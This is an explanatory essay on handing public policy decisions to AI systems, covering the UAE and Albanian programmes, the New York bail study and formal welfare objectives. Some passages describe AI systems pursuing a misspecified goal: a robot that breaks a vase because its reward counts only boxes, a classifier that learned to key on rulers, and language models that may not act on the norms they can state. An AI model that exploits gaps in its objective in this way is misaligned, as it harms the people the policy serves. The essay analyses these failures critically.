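# Delegating public policy decisions to AI systems and the hidden assumptions in specifying what humans want

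## What it means to hand a policy decision to an AI system

Public policy is the set of rules and spending choices a government uses to pursue its aims, such as who gets help with rent, which firm builds a road, and how much smoke a factory may emit. Elected politicians set the broad aims, officials turn them into detailed rules, and other officials apply those rules to people and firms. Governments now give a growing share of this work to computer systems. Older systems mostly score cases with a statistical formula. Many newer ones use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents, and operate other software.

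*Delegation* means giving an AI system some part of a public decision, from advising an official to deciding alone. In any of these roles, the system needs an aim. People can write the aim down as a formula or an instruction, or the system can learn one in training. A written aim nearly always leaves out some of what the public expects, since people assume that a government will respect many things no statute lists. Much of the difficulty in delegating policy comes from these omissions.

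### Degrees of delegation

A machine that *advises* leaves the decision with an official. A program might mark an application for a disabled parking badge as likely to qualify, and a clerk then approves or refuses it. A machine that *drafts* writes the text, such as a refusal letter, which the clerk corrects and signs. When a machine *decides subject to review*, its decision stands unless a person steps in. For example, a program might settle student grants overnight, and an officer then has two days to change an award before the letters go out. A machine *decides alone* when nobody reviews the individual decision, as with traffic lights that give a longer green to whichever road has the longer queue.

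Engineers and lawyers speak of a *human in the loop* when a person must approve a machine's decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. Some legal systems require such review for decisions with serious consequences. Having a reviewer does not determine how much the machine decides in practice. A clerk with two hundred files a day and a program that is usually right may accept every recommendation unread, in which case the program is making the decisions even though its formal role is to advise.

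The kind of decision matters as much as the degree of delegation. *Applying* a policy means fitting an existing rule to a case, such as deciding whether a family with a given income and three children qualifies for a rent subsidy. *Choosing* a policy means setting the rule for everyone, including whether the subsidy should exist and what the income limit should be. An error in applying the rule usually harms one family, which can compare the decision with the rule and appeal. An error in choosing the rule affects everyone under it, and often there is no higher rule to compare it with, only the voters' opinion of the result.

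*Discretion*, the freedom of an official or a machine to choose within a rule, blurs the line between making policy and applying it. For example, a council may be able to waive a fee in cases of hardship. An official who decides what counts as hardship, one applicant at a time, gradually makes policy. A program that takes over the job makes that policy all at once, because it applies a single threshold to every applicant from the first day.

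### Objectives, proxies and optimisation

An imaginary city has 40,000 rented flats and enough housing inspectors for 200 visits a week. The council wants tenants to live in safe homes. A computer cannot act on that goal as stated, so the city's data team writes a program that picks the 200 flats where inspectors can expect to find the most violations of the housing code.

The number of violations found is the program's *objective*, the quantity its builders set it to raise or lower. The *specification* is the full statement, in words or code, of what the system should achieve and the limits on how it may do so. Here it contains the objective, the ceiling of 200 visits and perhaps a ban on visiting the same flat twice in a month. The number of violations found is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about, here safety.

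*Optimisation* means searching among possible actions for the one that scores best on the objective. The program first uses complaints, past visits and the age of the building to estimate the expected number of violations v in each flat. It then looks for the list of 200 flats with the largest total v. Because the objective is so simple, the program can find this list by sorting the flats by v and taking the top 200.

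Suppose flat A has an expected 1.5 violations, all of them loose handrails and missing notices. Flat B has an expected 0.2, a one-in-five chance of a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide. The program ranks A far above B. If the team counts a dangerous boiler as much as twenty handrails, B's score rises to 4 and it ranks above A, which stays at 1.5. Data about buildings can't show whether the right weight is five, twenty or a hundred. Someone on the data team chose a weight of one, perhaps without noticing, by deciding to count all violations alike.

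The specification also leaves some things out. Council members would object if no inspector visited one district for ten years, or if landlords began to evict the tenants whose complaints had brought the inspector. These objections reflect *unstated values*, which people expect a policy to respect although its written aim does not mention them. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want, so a program can carry out its specification perfectly and still be poorly aligned if the specification omits such values.

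### A formula and an instruction

The city's program has an explicit objective. An auditor can find the weight on boilers in the code, and the council can vote to change it. A language model told to "plan next week's inspections so that tenants are safe" has no such line of code. Its developers adjusted the model's internal numbers until it predicted text well, and then until its answers earned high ratings from people or other programs. They did not optimise it for the safety of this city's tenants, so how it interprets "safe", and how many handrails it trades against a boiler, depends on what it learned in training.

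Giving a language model written instructions for choosing which homes to inspect can have an advantage over using a formula. The model's training text contains a great deal about how people expect public bodies to behave, so it may point out that a district would get no visits even if the instructions don't mention districts. But a small change in wording may also change the list of homes, and a tenant who asks why the inspector never came cannot look up the weight that decided it. A government that drafts rules with a language model, as the US Transportation Department has begun to do with Google's Gemini, also delegates through instructions and has no formula to publish.

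### The case for delegation

Supporters argue that no legislator can read every statute, judgment and set of statistics that a new bill touches, while a machine can at least process them all. The United Arab Emirates acted on this argument early. In April 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025), it set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI to draft, review and amend federal and local laws, and to estimate their effects on the population and the economy from a central database. Officials expected the system to automate 70% of lawmaking. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, promised it would make the process "faster and more precise", in a statement quoted by The Decoder.

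Supporters also complain that officials are slow and inconsistent. Two caseworkers with the same file can reach different answers, while a fixed formula gives the same answer every time (a language model may not). The process can be worse higher up. Laura Gilbert, a former head of data science at 10 Downing Street, recalls in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) watching four men from the same school make policy overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. She thinks such policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the obvious questions of the people who would have to deliver them.

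Her main example is the British probation reform of 2014. The Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results, measured by reoffending, without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

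Gilbert uses this story to criticise human policymaking, and the criticism is fair. The story also shows how much people must settle before a machine can help. The share of people who reoffend and the total number of offences are both reasonable proxies for public safety, but they moved in opposite directions. An AI system would have scored the reform as a modest success if its objective were to lower the share who reoffend, and as a failure if its objective were to lower total offences.

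The remaining argument for delegation concerns corruption. An official who awards a contract can take a bribe or favour a cousin, but a program has no money or relatives of its own. Albania's government has relied on this argument more than any other, and its experience with public tenders, described below, helps test it.

### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of the UAE federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to *agentic AI* within two years. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) describes agentic AI as systems that not only answer questions but can also carry out tasks, manage processes and coordinate several actions independently. The official announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (Dubai Media Office), gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It added that the government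 would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopted the change.

The first agents applied existing policy. Dubai Media Office lists four of them, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The tax agent, for instance, checks data and helps review returns. The Cabinet also approved a list of services for the first phase, which Dubai Media Office groups into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

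In late summer 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched a separate system of 32 AI advisers to analyse the programmes, policies and legislation that come before it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers estimate each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact and make recommendations based on an approved set of inputs and sources. The system only advises, but the people who approve the sources and decide how to weigh social harm against financial gain influence every recommendation. An August workshop for more than 100 federal officials had introduced frameworks for classifying tasks, under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

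On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for the programme. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, gives the targets:

- agentic AI in support of 50% of government operations, services and procedures
- training for 80,000 federal employees
- at least 90% of the agentic models and systems in use on secure government infrastructure
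- at least 50% less time to carry out operations and develop strategies
- a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs

The same meeting approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an assistant through which users of federal services will be able to deal with the government from March 2027. Two days later, Gokulan reports, the government named the first 17 companies and institutions to join FedAI as partners.

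These targets are proxies too. The 50% figure counts operations, and an operation may be a reply about opening hours or the refusal of a residence permit, so the figure doesn't measure how much power over people's lives has moved to AI systems. Time is easy to measure, but quality and accuracy have to be defined before anyone can improve them by 90%. A ministry assessed on speed has a reason to prefer a convenient definition.

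The legal limits came last, in a federal decree-law on AI in federal bodies that the government issued on 8 December 2026. Al Amir (2026) sets out its main terms in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Federal bodies may use AI systems to perform their functions and make decisions without amending the separate laws that govern each body. The systems may analyse and recommend in discretionary matters, but they may not exercise discretionary powers. Under the law, using AI does not count as a transfer of a public body's powers, so the body remains responsible. People must be told of any substantive part AI played in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and to ask for a review. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) summarises the requirement as human review of AI-generated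 decisions, recommendations and procedures.

On these terms, a machine could calculate a fee from a fixed schedule, but an official would still decide whether to waive it for hardship. That falls well short of the "autonomous" decision-making of April, at least for anything that calls for judgement. How far short depends on details still to come, because the law requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy but leaves the general regulations to the Cabinet. An official may also accept a machine's recommendation every time in a discretionary matter, and the published terms don't define when that becomes the machine's decision. In June, Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) had reported a similar worry among specialists, who warned that governance had to move from policy documents into working controls.

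### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on Albania's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet responsible for public procurement, the buying of goods, works and services with public money. He promised to transfer decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella step by step, and said this would make public tenders entirely free of corruption. He was promising to delegate at or near the highest degree, in a field where a single decision can be worth millions.

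Progress since then has been slower than the title of minister suggests. The Media and Information Agency's official notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, says the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, to automate the process, cut costs and increase transparency. In a November 2026 speech on a new model of centralised purchasing, published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella "is being prepared" to offer algorithmic solutions for every stage. Firms would no longer have to collect documents for a bid, because Diella would assemble a virtual file on each firm from more than 40 public registers. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*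 (2026) reported that the government had released a video of the Diella avatar presenting the model. Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, which will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

The prime minister's statements about who will decide are hard to reconcile. At the Paris Peace Forum that same month, he was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). According to the Media and Information Agency's summary of his speech at home, technology will support every link in the process while decision-making remains human. The wording is the agency's paraphrase, but it appears on a government page and describes much less delegation than the promise of 2025. Rama also said in the speech that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications,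 the calculation of price ceilings and the examination of bids. It is hard to tell from this whose view would prevail if Diella and an official disagreed about a bid.

The corruption argument depends heavily on those earlier stages. An official who wants a particular firm to win can write technical requirements that only that firm meets, and a machine that scores the bids impartially will then pick it. Taking the final choice away from officials does little to prevent corruption if they still write the requirements, so Diella's planned role in drafting them could matter more than any power to name the winner.

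A system for detecting such favours would need an objective, and the available measures are imperfect. Rama cited the fall in procedures without competition, from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year, and the share of contracts that attracted a single bid, which in 2025 was 23% in Albania and 32.3% in the European Union. Both figures reflect competition to some degree, but a favoured firm can lower the single-bid share by asking a friendly company to submit a losing bid.

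## What democratic policy leaves unsaid

Democratic governments often have no agreed aim to give a machine, because the politicians who voted for a policy wanted different things from it. The economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller raised this problem in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*, 2020). Building an AI system requires an explicit objective, and writing one down may expose trade-offs that had been implicit. Coyle and Weller thought this was among the hardest difficulties in getting AI systems to explain their decisions, which many people wanted at the time and most researchers treated as a technical task.

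Coyle set out the steps of the argument in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, an essay Brookings published the same year. Many policies begin as compromises between people with different goals, and these compromises hold because nobody has to settle which goal comes first. Coyle writes that "compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions." A machine-learning system, however, needs a precisely specified objective, so automating the policy forces someone to settle what the politicians left open. A better explanation of the system's calculations can't help, because the compromise never specified that objective.

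Her example is an emergency loan scheme for businesses hit by the pandemic. The money could go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Ministers can set criteria for the scheme without deciding which matters more. To automate the choice, they would have to pick an objective, such as saving jobs, maximising repayments, or a mixture of the two.

Suppose the scheme has £500,000 left and two firms have each asked for all of it. Each will close without the loan. A restaurant group employs 40 people and would on average repay half the money, while a software firm employs 10 and would repay nine-tenths. Lending to the restaurants saves 30 more jobs but costs the government £200,000 more in expected losses, so it is the better choice only if a saved job is worth more than about £6,700. Giving the two aims "equal weight" still requires someone to decide how many pounds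 a job is worth, because jobs and pounds have no common scale.

A parliament can pass the scheme without discussing that figure. It can offer loans to any firm that was solvent before the pandemic and has since lost a third of its sales. Members who care about jobs and those who care about public spending can both vote for those criteria.

Coyle's argument is too broad here. A simple program needs no objective to check whether a firm was solvent and has lost a third of its sales. A machine needs one when it ranks, predicts or chooses, for instance because the money won't cover every eligible firm. A language model told to "lend the money sensibly" will rank the firms without a stated objective, but its choices will still imply a price per job that no one voted on.

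### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of compromise an *incompletely theorized agreement* in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People accept a rule or a result, usually with some modest reason for it, but don't agree on the deeper theory that would justify it. For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, while others support it because they think rare species keep ecosystems stable or because they hope to find new medicines.

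Sunstein sees virtues in this. Judges have many cases and little time, and citizens with opposed beliefs have to go on living together. Citizens show one another respect when they settle a dispute without attacking each other's deepest commitments.

Supporters of an endangered species law can agree to list species as protected without deciding how much to spend on each. They would start to disagree as soon as a program had to divide a fixed budget among the species. One group might spread the money evenly. Another would favour a plant whose roots hold a riverbank together, and a third would favour a sea sponge with unusual chemistry.

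Conversely, people can agree on a general principle without agreeing on what it requires. Sunstein notes that legislators have often managed to create a regulator only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety". People who took no part in the agreement then decide what those words mean in practice. If a regulator asks an AI system to draft the rules, the system makes much of that decision.

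Sunstein opens the first lecture with a remark by Stephen Breyer, who had helped write sentencing guidelines for US federal courts before he joined the Supreme Court. Breyer said the sentencing commission had relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments when good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves and compare lists with their friends.

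This story complicates Coyle's argument, because the commission's members agreed on numerical guidelines without sharing a theory of punishment. Legislators might likewise agree on £6,700 per job, each for their own reasons, as they do on a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. A machine needs only the number, not a theory behind it. But a price per job may be harder to agree on than a speed limit. Any driver can tell what a speed limit requires, while a price per job affects thousands of rankings that no legislator can picture when voting.

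### Values that go without saying

Disagreement about aims accounts for only part of what policies leave out. Other values go unmentioned because almost everyone takes them for granted. If the lending program's objective were to save as many jobs as possible for each pound, its specification could easily omit all of the following:

- Rights act as limits, whatever the gain from crossing them. People would not accept a rule that refused loans to firms owned by women, even if the data showed that such firms failed more often.
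- Applicants expect a fair procedure and reasons. A refused firm should learn why and have a chance to correct a wrong figure, even if the answer stays the same.
- Proportionality means that a penalty should fit the fault. A café that overstated its staff by one person should repay the difference and keep its premises.
- Officials should treat like cases alike. A program working through a fixed budget may fund one café and refuse its nearly identical neighbour because of a tiny difference in score.
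- Most people want some mercy in hard cases, such as that of a baker who missed the deadline because she was in hospital.
- Reversible choices have a value of their own when nobody knows what will work. Ministers may prefer short loans that they can extend to a sale of public land, which would fund more loans but which they could not undo.
- Democracies leave later voters free to choose. A thirty-year state guarantee might save the most jobs today, but several future parliaments would have to honour it.

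Many of these values are written in a constitution or in the general law on how public bodies must behave, though not in the loan scheme's own aim. They also conflict. Mercy for the baker means unequal treatment for another baker who missed the deadline for a similar reason but never thought to ask. Adding seven clauses to the specification would still leave someone to decide which one gives way. Formulas that count only people's well-being also have no natural place for several of these values.

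### How courts and officials fill the gaps

Governments have managed with incomplete instructions because other people, including judges, complete them. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works*, an English case of 1863, a statute let a local board demolish a house if the builder had not given notice before starting work. The statute had no provision for hearing the builder first. The board pulled down Cooper's unfinished house without asking for his side, and he sued and won. One of the judges, Sir John Byles, held that "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature". Sunstein goes further and treats some lawmaking when the law is applied as part of the ideal of the rule of law.

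Most gaps never reach a court. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes the people who deal with them. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more clients than they have time for, under rules that are often vague or contradictory. They cope by developing routines and shortcuts, which Lipsky argued in effect become the policy. A loan officer who phones the hospital before rejecting a late form shows mercy that no rule requires. The same freedom lets another officer favour articulate applicants, and Lipsky also described workers who pick the clients most likely to succeed. A program that replaces these officers removes their favouritism, though it may introduce its own, and it won't phone the hospital unless someone thinks to specify that it should.

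Private contracts have similar gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, uses them to explain why AI systems go wrong. One example is a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves out that neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists have found several reasons why people leave such gaps, and the paper matches these reasons to gaps in the reward that designers give an AI system, which is the score it learns to raise. Statutes have gaps for much the same reasons.

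| Why contracts have gaps | A similar gap in a statute | A similar gap in an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | A loan law has no rule for firms that merge during the pandemic | Designers fail to foresee a harmful side effect |
| Covering every case costs too much | The law asks firms to take "reasonable" steps | Designers decide not to code every contingency |
| A court could not check the facts | Parliament cannot define a "genuine" effort to keep staff | No known method can teach the system the value |
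| The parties plan to renegotiate | Parliament must review the scheme after two years | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave the gap to a judge | A regulator decides what counts as a margin of safety | Someone outside the design team completes the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a thought experiment about moving boxes to show how people handle what their agreements leave out. Designers reward a robot for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker with the same terms walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract that she should avoid such damage.

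Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can solve this by writing the missing norms into the machine. If the boxes hold medical supplies that injured people need at once, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people. The two recommend building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular setting, much as the worker does.

The comparison with public policy is weaker in two ways. A judge usually fills a gap in a contract after one dispute between two parties, while a lending program may have refused thousands of firms before the first one appeals. The worker also has something to lose, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that fines and lost business are hard to replicate for a machine. Current language models can describe the norm about vases, but they may not act on it.

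### The case for stating the objective

Officials who quietly fill gaps in a policy can also fill them badly, and outsiders may never find out. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases its defence of algorithms on this point. Sunstein, one of its four co-authors, had praised agreements without a theory, but he also helped make this case for explicit aims.

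Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues begin their argument with the difficulty of proving discrimination. A woman who sues an employer for rejecting her has to show why it did so, but the manager may lie or may not know. They cite experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. When asked afterwards, the subjects kept denying that the others had influenced them.

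An algorithm's decisions are easier to examine than a manager's, if investigators have access to the algorithm. A training program uses past data and an objective to produce a second program that scores candidates. Investigators can check which data the training program used and which outcome the objective rewarded. They can also rerun the scoring program with one fact about an applicant changed, which is impossible with a manager's decision.

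Algorithms can make trade-offs visible. A college may want high first-year grades and also more students from minority groups whose schools were poor. An algorithm can calculate how far average grades would fall for each increase in minority admissions, and the college then has to choose. Admissions officers who balance the two aims in their heads make the same kind of choice, but other people can't see how much of one aim they are giving up for the other, and the officers may not know either.

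This objection is serious when applied to Coyle's loan scheme. Because Parliament didn't say how to weigh jobs against repayment, loan officers had to choose, and each could apply a different price per job without telling anyone. Coyle's own evidence partly supports the objection. She writes that if ministers had openly stated their aim of preventing grade inflation in the 2020 school exam results, statisticians might have warned them of the consequences.

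Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make their claim on the condition that designers store the training data and every other component of the algorithm, and open them to examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. A government department that buys a scoring system and accepts the seller's claim of trade secrecy gets few of the benefits they describe.

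### The New York bail study

Three of the four researchers had already compared human and machine decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a large study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court.

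The 2017 working paper draws on records of 1,460,462 cases from New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 involved a decision about release. The researchers set 203,338 of these aside for a final check, trained a program on 80% of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 111,000 cases. The program combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict the chance of a missed court date.

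The judges and the program disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the program's top 1% for risk of missing court, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

A fair comparison had to account for the 26.4% of defendants whom judges jailed, because no one knows what they would have done if released. The researchers first addressed this by comparing judges of differing leniency. The work rota largely determines who hears a case, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of them. The next fifth jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants, which cut missed appearances by 9.9%. Starting from the lenient judges' decisions and jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut by jailing only an additional 2.8%. This test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants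 would have behaved, because judges had in fact released everyone it adds to the jail.

The headline results come from a second exercise, in which the researchers simulated a policy where the program ranked everyone. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The published version reports up to 24.7% less crime with no change in jailing, or up to 41.9% less jailing with no increase in crime. When the researchers made the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have offended if released, more than half of the reduction in crime and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained.

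"Crime" in these New York figures is shorthand for a missed court appearance, and the label could easily mislead a minister. Re-arrests fell by less in the same simulation, by 11.1% overall and 15% for violent crimes. All these gains assume that judges follow every recommendation.

### Omitted-payoff bias

A program can score better than a judge who has made no mistake. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first lives alone and has a 20% chance of missing court. The second has a 25% chance of missing court, but has three small children who would go into care if the defendant were detained. The judge releases the second. A program that ranks by risk releases the first, and so appears to reduce missed appearances from 25% to 20%.

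*Omitted-payoff bias*, as Kleinberg and colleagues call it, arises when the person deciding also cares about something that the score ignores. Someone who balances two goals cannot do better on one of them than an equally well-informed rival who pursues only that one. So when a machine outperforms a person on a single measure, the reason might be better prediction, or only that the person was also pursuing other goals.

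The researchers chose bail because the law narrows the aim for judges too, and then checked for other things judges might care about. For example, judges might worry mainly about violence, so the researchers checked whether the program reduced missed appearances while letting more violent people out. They found that every category of crime fell.

Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those jailed by judges and 90.1% of those jailed by the program. When the researchers capped the numbers from each group at the judges' level, the program kept almost all of its advantage. It could even lower the minority share of the jail population and still result in fewer missed appearances than the judges' decisions.

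Kleinberg and colleagues could not check whether judges were sparing parents or people with jobs, because the data covered neither. As an indirect test, they used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who had already been weighing everything well would have ignored the guidelines. This inference is weak, because a judge may also follow official guidelines to save time or avoid blame.

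Researchers at the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) later returned to the New York data with economist Ashesh Rambachan's method, which relaxes the assumptions. It allows for judges who have their own preferences and know things missing from the data, and tests whether their decisions could still reflect accurate predictions. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about risk, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This claim is more modest than the headline figures, but harder to explain away as a difference in what the judges wanted.

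Kleinberg and colleagues decline to extend their result to sentencing. When sentencing, judges consider the chance of reoffending, but also deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. Most public policy resembles sentencing more than bail, because few laws name a single legitimate aim that officials can check against a record a few months later.

### How much openness can reveal

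The bail study also contains evidence against leaving everything to individual discretion. The judges' unstated values did not reliably lead them to treat like cases alike. Among judges who heard similar cases, the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer defendants than the most lenient fifth. A paper co-written by Mullainathan, one of the bail researchers, reports that the same judge also treats cases differently from day to day.

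The researchers also trained a second program to imitate the judges' decisions, using no information about who later missed court. Following this program would have produced roughly half the improvement of following the one that predicted risk. So the judges' general tendencies were better than their individual decisions, and much of the variation from those tendencies in particular cases seems to have been noise. But because the test counts only missed appearances, a judge's kindness to a parent would also look like noise.

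A stated objective helps most when it includes a number people can argue about. The police in Durham, England, and the University of Cambridge developed a tool with such a number, according to *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020). The tool treats releasing someone who then commits a violent crime as a worse error than detaining someone who would not have reoffended, so it makes about twice as many errors of the cautious kind. A councillor who thinks this too harsh or too lenient can ask for a different weighting. Weighting the errors equally, as in the housing inspections, would also have been a choice, but a less visible one.

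Someone still has to define a stated value such as racial fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at the racial make-up of the jail population, while Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) compared Black and white defendants with the same underlying potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues show that an algorithm can discriminate between such defendants when its inputs differ systematically by race, and that correcting the inputs can remove the discrimination. Manley points out that many mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Publishing the objective lets the public see which definition the designers used, but people still have to argue about whether it was the right one.

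In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022), the philosopher Rune Nyrup examines what such disclosure can achieve. Designers can explain the values behind their choices, for example why they measured a "good employee" by sales figures. Nyrup thinks this works well for choices they knew they were making but does little for consequences they did not foresee. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear in photographs next to a ruler. Its designers would not have mentioned rulers in an honest account of their aims. Nyrup therefore also wants designers to test and report a system's likely effects, although this works only if someone can recognise the harm.

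The bail researchers could test for violence and race but not for children, because the records covered only the first two. Stating an objective openly exposes trade-offs only among things someone has measured, and many of the values listed above, especially mercy, depend on facts that no one collected in advance.

Coyle also gives a political reason for caution. A bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, so making the objective explicit causes little trouble. In policing or child welfare, people may distrust the institution itself, and she considers it naive to expect a published objective to settle that conflict. She would restore trust in the institution before handing its decisions to a machine.

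Manley's proposals are more practical. She wants public bodies to state and justify their objective and the weight they give to each kind of error, and to explain how any individual decision can be challenged. Publishing the price per job would let voters dispute the loan scheme as a whole, while an appeal would let the baker tell someone that she had been in hospital.

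## Writing public welfare as a formula

A published price per job would settle one trade-off in one loan scheme, but a government that wanted a machine to set taxes, benefits and spending together would have to settle thousands at once. Economists' standard tool for this is a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns every person's well-being into one score for society. A machine can then search for the policy with the highest score.

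In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) start with a parliament that sets tax rates and public spending. Its members can't absorb all the economic data and the pleas of millions of people, but a machine might. Voters would have good reason to distrust a machine whose aim they couldn't check in advance, though, and a single bad decision could outweigh the benefits. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore define alignment mathematically and ask what a machine would have to know to satisfy that definition.

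### From personal scores to a score for society

In this definition, each person has a *utility* for every possible state of society, a number that rises with the person's satisfaction. All utilities lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, so nobody can outweigh everyone else by being infinitely miserable. A formula called the *power mean* combines the utilities u₁ to u_N of N people:

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) / N)^(1/q)

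The number q controls how much low utilities pull down the score W. When q is 1, W is the ordinary average. When q is 0, W becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N utilities. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

Imagine a country of three people that has to choose between three policies:

| Policy | Utilities | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
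|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 4 | 5.33 | 5.24 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A has the highest average, B the highest geometric mean and C the highest minimum. A ranks first when q is above about 0.42, C when q is below about −2.4, and B in between. No fact about the three people determines q. An engineer who sets q to 1 has decided that the gains of two people justify leaving the third person's welfare at 1, which is a political decision even if it looks like a technical setting.

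In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) describes other choices that come before this one. Designers must decide whether the formula should count only citizens, or also foreigners, future generations and animals. They must also decide whether a person's welfare means legal rights, resources, opportunities or satisfaction. Kasy still recommends the framework, because it forces people to state who gains and who loses. He adds that it can be used in reverse, to infer from any set of policies the weights on different people's welfare that would justify it. He reads those weights as a measure of who holds power.

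### The comparisons each formula needs

Berdoz and Wattenhofer narrow the choice to power means by imposing conditions on how society ranks its options. The method must work for any utilities people might have, treat everyone alike, follow any unanimous preference, and rank two options without regard to a third. It must also give the same ranking whenever two sets of utilities contain the same usable information. This last condition makes the choice of formula depend on the comparisons people can make.

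| What people can compare | Example | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only one person's own options | Ann prefers the first policy to the second | None |
| Gains and losses of different people | Ann gains more than Bob loses | Average |
| Levels of different people | Ann is worse off than Bob | Minimum or maximum |
| Both gains and levels | Both of the above | Average, minimum or maximum |
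| Ratios | Bob is twice as satisfied as Ann | Any power mean |

The geometric mean favours policy B, which may look like a sensible compromise between A and C, but this formula is available only in the last row. A politician who used it to defend B would have to believe that "twice as satisfied" is meaningful.

### A government as a decision process

Governments make decisions repeatedly, and each one changes the options available later. Berdoz and Wattenhofer model this as a *social Markov decision process*. In each period, the state of society describes the condition of every person and their surroundings. The machine takes one of the actions that people have delegated to it, such as raising a tax by one point. Society then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The machine's reward is the value of W in the new state.

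Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every period of delay. If γ is 0.9 and each period is a year, welfare ten years later counts about 35% as much as welfare now, and welfare fifty years later about 0.5%. Under this definition, a machine is *aligned* if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected total of discounted welfare.

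No real machine could do this exactly, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a *probably approximately aligned* policy. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected total is within ε of the best possible total. People choose the tolerances δ and ε.

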